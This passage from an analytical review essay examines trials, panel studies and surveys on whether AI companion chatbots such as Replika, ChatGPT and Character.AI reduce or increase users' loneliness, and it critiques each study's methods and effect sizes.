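Four weeks after the trial, the researchers asked participants whether they had continued. Of the 65 people who answered in each group, 40 (62%) had continued with the word games and 14 (22%) with Replika. Twenty-six were still playing the games, and six were still chatting with Replika.

This result is evidence against the idea that companions hook whoever tries them. But some participants may have played Wordle before they joined, and most people given a companion by a researcher probably hadn't wanted one. The result doesn't show how hard it would be to stop for someone who chose a companion, paid for it and talked to it every night for a year.

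### Four weeks of ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Seven of the eleven researchers worked at the MIT Media Lab and the other four at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

The researchers randomised two features independently, which produced nine groups:

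- **Mode:** participants used text, a neutral voice, or an engaging voice that was more expressive in both its tone and its words.
- **Conversation:** participants discussed a personal subject, such as what they were most grateful for, a non-personal one, such as how historical events had shaped technology, or anything they liked.

At the start and end, participants reported how lonely they were and how much they socialised with other people. The researchers also measured emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms other parts of life.

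#### What the assigned conditions did

In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, though this advantage shrank with heavier use. A revised version from October reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

A randomised trial can lose the benefit of its randomisation if the analysis adjusts for something the treatment affected. The earlier analysis compared people in different modes after adjusting for how many minutes a day they had used ChatGPT, but the mode affected the minutes. People talked to the engaging voice for an average of 6.2 minutes a day and used text for 4.4.

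A person who spent six minutes a day with the engaging voice was typical of that group, whereas a person who spent the same time with text was unusually keen. If keen users tend to be lonelier, comparing people with equal use will make text look worse even when the mode makes no difference to anyone. Comparing the groups as the researchers originally assigned them avoids this problem.

The engaging voice is this trial's closest equivalent to a warm companion, and its lack of effect on loneliness is consistent with the British trial by Kirk and colleagues. The attachment results are less consistent, because warmth increased separation distress in the British trial. Differences in the measures probably explain some of this. It is easy to agree that finishing the week's conversations is a little sad, whereas the dependence questionnaire in this trial covered needing the chatbot and being distressed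 without it. Most people scored near the bottom of that questionnaire, and the average was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

#### What heavy users had in common

Everyone received the same instructions, but some participants averaged one minute of use a day and one averaged nearly 28. Those who used ChatGPT more finished the month lonelier, socialised less, and had higher scores for dependence and problematic use, though these links were small.

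Fang and colleagues allowed for how lonely people were at the start, which deals with the simplest objection, that lonely people use chatbots more. But events during the month could still have affected both use and loneliness. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might well talk to ChatGPT for longer and feel lonelier by the fourth, even if the conversations were helping. To find out whether heavy use does harm, researchers would have to assign people different amounts of use, such as five or thirty minutes a day.

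The same caution applies to the exploratory finding that people with a stronger tendency to become emotionally attached were lonelier at the end of the trial, and that people who trusted the chatbot more were more dependent on it. A developer would expect a companion to work best for these two groups.

#### No group without AI

Across all nine groups in the first analysis, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so it cannot show how using ChatGPT affects people compared with not using it. Text and free conversation, which the researchers called their control conditions, were controls only for the effects of voice and a set topic. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the time of year could have caused both declines.

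### Ordinary life in France

A French trial was much larger and included the missing comparison group. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked one group of adults to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with any generative AI tool they liked. The other group carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports 12,365 participants, half in each group. The trial's AEA RCT Registry entry, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, lists its dates as January and February 2026. Both groups lived through the same winter, so the season can't explain a difference between them.

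People in the AI group enjoyed the conversations but became lonelier than the comparison group. They also reported lower life satisfaction and more depressive feelings, ate dinner alone more often and spent less time with friends and family. Fréget and colleagues preregistered their analysis and found adverse effects in every category of outcome they examined.

This trial is the strongest evidence so far that regular personal conversations with AI can leave people slightly worse off. It was big enough to detect a difference of about 0.05 standard deviations, which is far too small for any one person to notice, so a statistically significant result does not imply serious harm. But some people in the AI group will have skipped their conversations, and some in the comparison group will have used AI for company anyway, which would make the measured difference smaller than the effect on people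 who followed the instructions.

Compared with the other trials, the result is less of an outlier than it looks. The fourth column below applies the rule of thumb to each trial's number of participants. Analyses that adjust for participants' initial loneliness can detect somewhat smaller differences than this rule suggests.

| Trial | Length | Comparison | Detectable difference (standard deviations) | Loneliness with the chatbot |
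|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 2 weeks | A fellow student, or a daily sentence | 0.40 | Higher than with the student, the same as with the sentence |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Word games | 0.45 | No reliable difference |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Other modes or topics in ChatGPT | 0.22 | No reliable difference |
| Fréget and colleagues | 4 weeks | Life as usual | 0.05 | Higher |

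If talking to a chatbot every day raised or lowered people's loneliness by a tenth of a standard deviation, the three smaller trials would probably have missed it. Their null results are therefore compatible with the French trial's result, and only that trial was large enough to distinguish a small harm from no effect.

#### What caused the harm

The comparison groups also differed in how they spent their time. In the Princeton trial, the word games took as long as Replika did, so any harm from losing that time would have affected both groups equally. In the French trial, only one group had a new daily task, so the difference between the groups could reflect at least three things: talking to an AI, having less time for something else, and thinking about personal matters every day.

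People ate more dinners alone, but lost time is unlikely to be the only reason, since a short conversation takes up little of an evening. Louis Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that talking to an AI may sometimes reinforce a grievance or prolong brooding, and leave a person a little less inclined to go out or call somebody. Alternatively, a pleasant chat may reduce the wish for company.

The behavioural scientist Nicholas Epley gave the same reporter a different explanation, that a chatbot cannot provide the sense of being known by another person, so the conversation creates no meaningful connection. That could explain why chatbots fail to reduce loneliness in the long run, but not why people would end up lonelier than if they had never had the conversation. It also seems to conflict with the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, in which people did feel heard by a companion, though that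 feeling may fade by the next morning.

Brooding could explain the small difference in emotional health between the emotional and political conversations in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. But it can't explain why the ChatGPT users studied by Zhao and colleagues became less lonely after giving up assistants they had mostly used for practical tasks.

A third group in the French trial, writing privately about their lives for the same length of time, could have helped show whether something about the conversation with the AI made people lonelier. If the writers had also become lonelier, the AI would not have been the cause.

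Trials of this kind also cannot hide the task's purpose from participants. Someone asked to confide in a machine every evening for a month may start to wonder why they have nobody else to tell, and so report more loneliness. The increase in dinners eaten alone is harder to explain as a change in how people answered the questions.

#### How far the result applies to companions

The French participants chose their own tool, and most people who turn to AI for emotional support use general-purpose assistants, so the trial was realistic in that respect. But it tested conversations that researchers had asked people to have, and it did not test the effects of a bond. Someone who chats with an assistant once a day only because a study asks them to may feel no bond with it.

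This limits what we can learn from the trial about whether a stronger bond leaves users better off. A defender of companions could argue that the French participants had the drawbacks of confiding in a machine without the comfort of a relationship. The trial by Kirk and colleagues partly answers that argument, because its warm chatbots did strengthen users' attachment and the users' health was no better as a result.

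### Longer trials and lonelier people

In a trial that PsyPost described in October 2025, researchers in China recruited 120 students with severe loneliness and randomly assigned half of them to use Replika. Loneliness was lower in the Replika group after one, three and five months. This is the most encouraging result for companions among the longer trials, and the students had more loneliness to relieve than the average member of the public, who has little.

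The result is also hard to attribute to Replika's companionship alone. Participants followed a detailed plan in which they regularly told the chatbot how they felt and used it for help with their studies. A lonely student who is coping better with coursework may have more energy for other people, and a structured plan could help regardless of the software. The fairest comparison would be with students who followed an equally detailed plan using a diary, a tutor or a plain assistant.

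Still, the Chinese and French results need not conflict. A severely lonely student may have had few dinners with friends to give up, whereas a typical French adult had some. If companions help mainly when they fill empty time and do harm mainly when they replace contact with people, their average effect will depend on who takes part. The Princeton trial does not support this idea, since its vulnerable participants reported no greater effects on their relationships than the others did. But only 31 of them were in the Replika group, too few to test it reliably.

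Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues, in which 89 people had a social or emotional conversation with a general-purpose or companion chatbot every day and 60 used AI and the internet as usual. The first group grew more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it, and they increasingly said they liked spending time with others. These results are more encouraging than those of the French study, which made a similar comparison, but people who like company more don't necessarily seek it out more, and this trial was less than a fiftieth of the size.

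The answer might also differ for isolated older people. Osmonbekov reports that loneliness fell among nearly 1,000 older adults who talked to a chatbot in a New York pilot programme, but mentions no comparison group. People in such a programme may also get more contact with its staff than they have had with anyone for months, which could itself reduce loneliness. A fair trial would give some participants the chatbot and others a regular phone call from a volunteer. It would also need a waiting-list group, because many places have no volunteers to make the calls.

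## Surveys and year-long studies of users

Most people in the trials had a companion because researchers gave them one, and few trials lasted longer than a month. Surveys and panel studies, which question the same people repeatedly, can cover people who chose to talk to a chatbot and have done so for months or years. But nobody assigned these people to heavy or light use, so the results depend on how well researchers allow for other differences between heavy and light users.

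### Which comes first, the loneliness or the chatbot

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. In each survey, 26% to 30% said they had used a chatbot socially in the past four months. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions, chatting regularly and looking for company, so some of these users may only have asked for advice.

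Participants also answered one question about how emotionally isolated from other people they had felt, and completed a broader measure of social connection.

A panel study separates the two directions by predicting each thing from earlier values of both. In its simplest form:

loneliness in May = a × loneliness in January + b × chatbot use in January

chatbot use in May = c × chatbot use in January + d × loneliness in January

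If people who talked to a chatbot more in January tend to be lonelier by May than others who were equally lonely in January, b is positive. If people who were lonelier in January use chatbots more by May than others who used them equally in January, d is positive. Both can be positive at once. A stricter version compares each person's loneliness and chatbot use with their own usual levels, so that lifelong shyness, for example, can't produce the link.

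Folk and Dunn found clearer evidence for one direction than for the other.

| Link over four months | Emotional isolation (one question) | Social connection (broader measure) |
|---|---|---|
| Lonelier people later used chatbots more | Yes | Yes |
| People who used chatbots more were later lonelier | Yes | No reliable link |

Both measures show that lonely people turn to chatbots, but only the single question shows that chatbot use then precedes more loneliness. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains that social connection is part of a person's stable self-image, which chatbot use would hardly change, whereas feelings of isolation shift more easily. That may be right, but a single question is also a noisier measure than a longer scale, so the two results may not really differ.

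Dunn expects the changes to be fairly subtle, and the study shows no sign of a runaway spiral, since average social use of chatbots did not rise over the year. Loneliness and chatbot use could each increase the other and still have little combined effect. Suppose a rise of one standard deviation in either raised the other by 0.1 standard deviations four months later (an invented figure). A rise of one standard deviation in loneliness would then raise chatbot use by 0.1 after four months, and that would raise loneliness by 0.01 four months after that.

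The design can't rule out a third factor that changes over time and affects both chatbot use and social connection. Folk and Dunn accounted for major events such as moving house, a break-up or becoming a parent. (Break-ups tended to precede lower social connection but not more chatbot use.) But questions about events could miss a gradual slide into depression. Someone who started to withdraw from friends in December might talk to ChatGPT more in January and feel isolated by May, even if the chatbot contributed nothing. Surveys four months apart also miss anything that comes and goes within days, so these results don't conflict with the brief relief that people feel after a chat. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions.

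### A year on Character.AI

Most of Folk and Dunn's participants did not use chatbots socially. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed a more relevant group, American adults who had used Character.AI for over a month and talked to at least three of its characters. The first survey had 1,182 respondents. About a year later, 439 of them answered a second survey, and 108 of those 439 had stopped using the chatbots.

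Losing nearly two-thirds of the sample is a serious problem, though it happened mainly because about 60% of the original respondents were no longer active on Prolific, the website where the researchers had recruited them. Those who came back had started with lower well-being, had used Character.AI less intensively and were more often single. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for these differences but acknowledge that the adjustment can't remove every bias.

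People who used the site intensively at the start were more likely to be using it a year later, and by then they also used it more for companionship and told the chatbots more about themselves. Of the 331 people who kept using the site, 173 described their relationship with the chatbots in companionable terms in the first survey, and 217 did so in the second.

The researchers measured well-being with questions about life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, belonging and support. They tested two ways companion use might lower it, one of which was through sustained use. People who used the chatbots more at the start also used them more a year later, and that later use was associated with lower well-being. Multiplying the estimates for these two steps gives an indirect association of −0.02 to −0.03 standard deviations.

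The other indirect link between chatbot use and well-being was through in-person contact. People who used the chatbots more at the time of the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. For intensity of use, the coefficients for these two links are about −0.17 and 0.14, so the indirect association with well-being is about −0.02.

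These numbers are very small. Someone whose use was one standard deviation above average at the start would, through sustained use, end the year about 0.03 standard deviations lower in well-being. Early use had no reliable direct link with later well-being once the analysis included later use.

The abstract overstates the role of human contact when it describes the links as "mainly explained" by it. For intensity of use, the indirect association through human contact is −0.02, and −0.06 remains after adjusting for that contact, so contact accounts for only about a quarter of the association. The remainder fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.074), which doesn't show that it is zero.

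Zhang and colleagues asked about time spent with other people only in the second survey, along with current chatbot use and current well-being, so we can't use the year between the surveys to work out which of these came first. A woman whose two closest friends moved away in the spring might see fewer people, feel worse and spend more evenings with a character, in which case her chatbot use would be a response to the loss.

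The French trial by Fréget and colleagues provides better evidence that chatbots displace human contact, since participants assigned to daily AI conversations saw less of friends and family. The survey shows a similar pattern among people who chose their companions. *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, from the Finnish research institute HIIT, describes a two-year study led by Aalto University, which found that relying on a companion for emotional support can, in the long term, pull users away from important human relationships.

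### Heavy use and disclosure

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of *The Rise of AI Companions*, reports an earlier survey by the same team, which questioned 1,131 American users of Character.AI once each. Of these users, 237 donated chat histories containing 464,687 messages. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that the work appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The team's two samples probably overlap, since it recruited users of the same site through Prolific over a similar period, so the surveys aren't independent confirmation of each other.

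The researchers identified companionship use from the main use people chose, the words they used for the relationship, and the content of their chats. On all three measures, people who used the chatbots for companionship reported lower well-being.

By contrast, people who scored high on intensity of use in general reported higher well-being when the researchers identified companionship from survey answers, but this association disappeared in the analysis based on donated chats. The intensity questionnaire, adapted from one about Facebook, may partly explain the positive association because it covers pride in using the chatbots as well as frequency. People who are pleased with a hobby tend to score high on both pride and well-being.

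The best-known finding is that companionship was most strongly associated with lower well-being among people who used the chatbots intensively or disclosed a lot to them. This finding is easy to misread. The figures below show the difference in well-being associated with one extra standard deviation of intensity or disclosure, calculated by adding the paper's coefficients.

| | People with another main use | People who mainly wanted companionship |
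|---|---|---|
| More intensive use | +0.30 | 0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01 |
| More self-disclosure | +0.08 | 0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30 |

Among people who mainly wanted companionship, heavy users were no worse off than light users. The gap between the two columns widened with heavier use because, among people with other purposes such as entertainment, heavy users reported higher well-being than light users.

More worryingly, people who wanted companionship and confided more in their chatbots reported lower well-being, although disclosure in human relationships usually brings people closer and does them good. But people with more troubles also have more to disclose. Of the donated conversations with a high level of disclosure, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts, and people who wrote about suicidal thoughts were presumably unwell before they opened the app.

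Both results also depend on how the researchers defined companionship. Only 11.8% of participants, or roughly 133 people, chose companionship as their main use. Zhang and colleagues also tried grouping people by how they described the relationship, which put about half of the sample in the companionship group. Under that definition, neither intensity nor disclosure reliably changed the link.

#### People with few close ties

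Participants with smaller networks of friends and family were more likely to use the chatbots mainly for companionship, and they disclosed more. The link with companionship use was weak, as network size, age, gender, relationship status and time on the site together explained about 3% of the variation in who named companionship as their main use.

Zhang and colleagues found that using AI for companionship went with lower well-being by about the same amount whatever the size of a person's social network. They didn't find that people with few friends did better with a companion than others did, as we'd expect if companions make up for missing friends, or worse, as we'd expect if companions are especially dangerous for isolated people. They also report a test that supposedly rules out all but a trivial difference, but this is hard to square with their own interval for that difference, −0.14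 to 0.28. Isolated people could still be moderately worse off with a companion than others are, or slightly better off.

In the paper's regression, intensive use went with higher well-being, and more so for people with small networks. The coefficients imply a difference in well-being of about 0.36 for someone whose network was one standard deviation smaller than average, and 0.14 for someone whose network was one standard deviation larger. This contradicts the Stanford HAI article, which says that intense use among people with small networks went with poor well-being.

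Zhang and colleagues describe the same result in terms of friendship. Having many friends made less difference to the well-being of heavy users, which the researchers take as a sign that heavy use may weaken the benefits of friendship. But the data would look the same if heavy use partly made up for having few friends, and a one-time survey can't show which explanation is right.

### Whether lonely people gain most or risk most

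Other surveys disagree more openly about lonely users. On the favourable side, a large Japanese survey by Nakagomi and colleagues found that people who used AI companions reported higher well-being, and that the link was strongest among the loneliest. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* (Liu, Shih and colleagues, 2026) cites this survey as a sign that lonely people may be especially sensitive to emotional support from AI.

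*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* surveyed people in the Chinese city of Guangzhou and similarly found that those who used AI for companionship were less lonely than others. The difference was larger among those with weaker human connections. This is consistent with the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, in which lonelier participants gained more from a chat, though very high loneliness ratings tend to fall towards the average even without a chat.

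Users often report benefits. In a survey Guingrich and Graziano ran before their Replika trial, regular users of companion chatbots said these relationships were good for their social health, while non-users expected harm. Users know their own lives better than non-users do, but people who felt that a companion was harming them had probably stopped using it, and those who remained were judging something they had chosen.

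Liu and colleagues' own survey supports the worry that lonely people are most at risk. It covered 666 adults in China, recruited from online communities for AI companions. People whose companion met more of their needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness were more emotionally dependent on it. This link was stronger among lonelier people, at about 0.41 in standardised terms for high loneliness and 0.23 for low loneliness.

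However, that difference is fragile. Among the 583 people who mainly used one of five named companion platforms, it was smaller and not significant (p = 0.083). Much of the overall result came from 83 people who used various other products. The questionnaires for met needs and dependence also overlap. The first includes an item about feeling "accepted and accompanied" by the companion, and the second includes one about feeling that it "really understands me as a person". Someone who is fond of their companion could agree with both and have no trouble stopping when they want to.

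Lonelier users in this sample also felt that their companion met more of their needs (a correlation of 0.34). This suggests that lonely people may get more out of a companion and, perhaps, become more dependent on it as a result.

#### Types of user

Averages might hide some groups that benefit and others that suffer. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, looked for such groups among 404 people who had used a companion chatbot at least weekly for a month or more. Only about 12% had started for companionship, while curiosity and entertainment were much more common reasons.

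People who had longer sessions were very slightly lonelier (a correlation of 0.10), but the link was no longer reliable after the researchers controlled for personality, social network and compulsive use. Neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and low mood, was the best predictor of loneliness, followed by the size of a person's social network.

The researchers then sorted the participants into seven types. Two of these, "fulfilled dependent users" (18% of the sample) and "lonely moderate users" (14%), scored high for compulsive use. The fulfilled users had below-average loneliness and adequate human relationships, while the lonely ones socialised little. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes conclude that similar habits can lead to very different outcomes.

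The data don't support that conclusion, because loneliness was one of the features that defined the types. Sorting people partly by loneliness will produce groups that differ in loneliness, whatever effect chatbots have on them. The types also aren't clearly separate. On a standard measure of how well people fit their own group, which runs from −1 to 1, this grouping scored −0.04. A score below zero means that, on balance, people resembled a neighbouring group at least as much as their own. The paper calls this "some overlap", which understates the problem.

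A newer study, *Self-Expansion Through AI*, instead grouped 467 people who used conversational AI socially by their relationship with it, then compared how lonely they were. It found five profiles that form a rough scale from treating the AI as a tool to being closely bonded with it. The most bonded profile had the lowest average loneliness (2.63) and the highest relatedness, while the most tool-like profile had the highest average loneliness (4.05). The profiles explained 34% of the variation in relatedness but only 4% of the variation in loneliness.

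This result counts against the stereotype that the people closest to their AI are the loneliest. It doesn't show that closeness protects people from loneliness, since those who form warm bonds easily may also have more of them with humans. The most bonded group was only 6.5% of the sample, or about 30 people, and it was reliably less lonely than only two of the other four groups. Even this group was, on average, undecided about whether the AI could feel anything. It also rated the AI's usefulness higher than any other group did.

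### Measures, samples and kinds of use

The disagreement about lonely people could come from what the researchers measured, whom they studied or what people were using the AI for.

| Study | People | Outcome | Result for lonely or isolated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakagomi and colleagues | Adults in Japan | Well-being | Use went with higher well-being, most strongly among the loneliest |
| *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* | Older adults in Guangzhou | Loneliness | Use went with less loneliness, especially among people with weaker human ties |
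| Zhang and colleagues | Character.AI users in the United States | Well-being | Companionship went with lower well-being, whatever the size of the network |
| Liu and colleagues | Companion users in China | Emotional dependence | Met needs went with more dependence, perhaps more so among lonely people |

The studies conflict partly because they measure different things. A lonely person can easily become both less lonely and more dependent on a companion. The Guangzhou survey found signs of this within one sample. Older people who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who didn't, but among the users, those who depended on it more were lonelier. Researchers would have called companions promising for isolated people or issued a warning, depending on which one of these comparisons they made.

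But this can't explain why companion use went with higher well-being in Japan and lower well-being on Character.AI, because both studies asked about well-being.

Differences between the samples are a better explanation for the conflicting results. The Guangzhou survey compared users with non-users in a community, and the Japanese survey seems to have done something similar. An older person who talks to an AI needs a suitable phone, reasonable eyesight and some confidence with technology, and may have a grandchild who set it up. All of these could go with better health and less loneliness, so users could look better off even if the AI did nothing for them. Everyone in the Character.AI sample could already use the technology, and the people who came mainly for companionship may have been those who lacked it. Selection could therefore produce a favourable result in one survey and an unfavourable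 one in another, even if companions had no effect in either. Adjusting for age or network size only partly solves this problem.

Differences in use probably matter too, though the surveys offer less evidence on this. Companionship on Character.AI often involves fiction, with romantic or intimate role-play in 68.0% of the donated sessions and dark or risky role-play in 30.7%. Older adults in Guangzhou who talked to an AI for company were presumably using it differently. People can also use an AI to prepare for conversations with other people. Dunn describes an experiment by Maheshka and colleagues in which participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have with someone. Those who practised it with an AI were more likely to have it than those who talked to the AI about something irrelevant. A survey that counts only hours of use would not distinguish such practice from time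 spent avoiding the conversation.

Dunn says it is still unknown whether chatbots help people who are severely lonely. She calls the question urgent because companies may offer these people products that do harm despite good intentions. Until more is known, her comparison with potato chips is a sensible guide. A starving person should eat them if there is nothing else, but they shouldn't replace better food.

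### Whether companions widen social inequality

If isolated people use companions more than others do, and companions further reduce their human contact, the technology could widen the gap between people with many friends and people with few. The Stanford HAI article describes this as a possible vicious circle. The gap could widen even if companions are no worse for isolated people than for anyone else, as long as isolated people use them more and the average effect is bad.

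There is good evidence that lonely or isolated people turn to chatbots more. Folk and Dunn found that loneliness predicted later chatbot use on both of their measures, and Zhang and colleagues found that people with smaller social networks were more likely to want companionship from Character.AI. The evidence that companions then do harm is weaker, but the French trial gives some reason to believe it.

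How much the gap would widen is a separate matter, and Zhang and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate. Compare someone whose network is one standard deviation smaller than average with someone whose network is one standard deviation larger:

- The person with the small network is about 6 percentage points more likely to use the chatbots mainly for companionship.
- After allowing for network size, people who use them that way score about 0.22 points lower on well-being.
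- The extra gap is therefore 0.06 × 0.22 = 0.013 points, even if companionship causes the whole difference.
- The gap that already goes with network size is about 0.98 points.

On these figures, companions would add little more than 1% to the existing gap. The estimate covers only people who already use Character.AI, so it leaves out any difference in who starts using companions. It would also rise if the effects built up over years or if far more isolated people came to rely on companions. Still, having few friends matters much more to well-being than using a companion does.

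There could also be an economic gap, with richer people paying for therapy, childcare and evenings out while others get a chatbot. The two Character.AI surveys can't be used to test this, because their analyses did not include income.

Zhang and colleagues raise another possible harm that surveys of users would miss. When someone spends an evening with a companion instead of calling a friend, the friend also goes without the call. This matters little if the friend has plenty of other company, but a friend who doesn't may end up lonelier without ever having used a companion. Researchers would have to survey users' friends and families to find out whether this happens.
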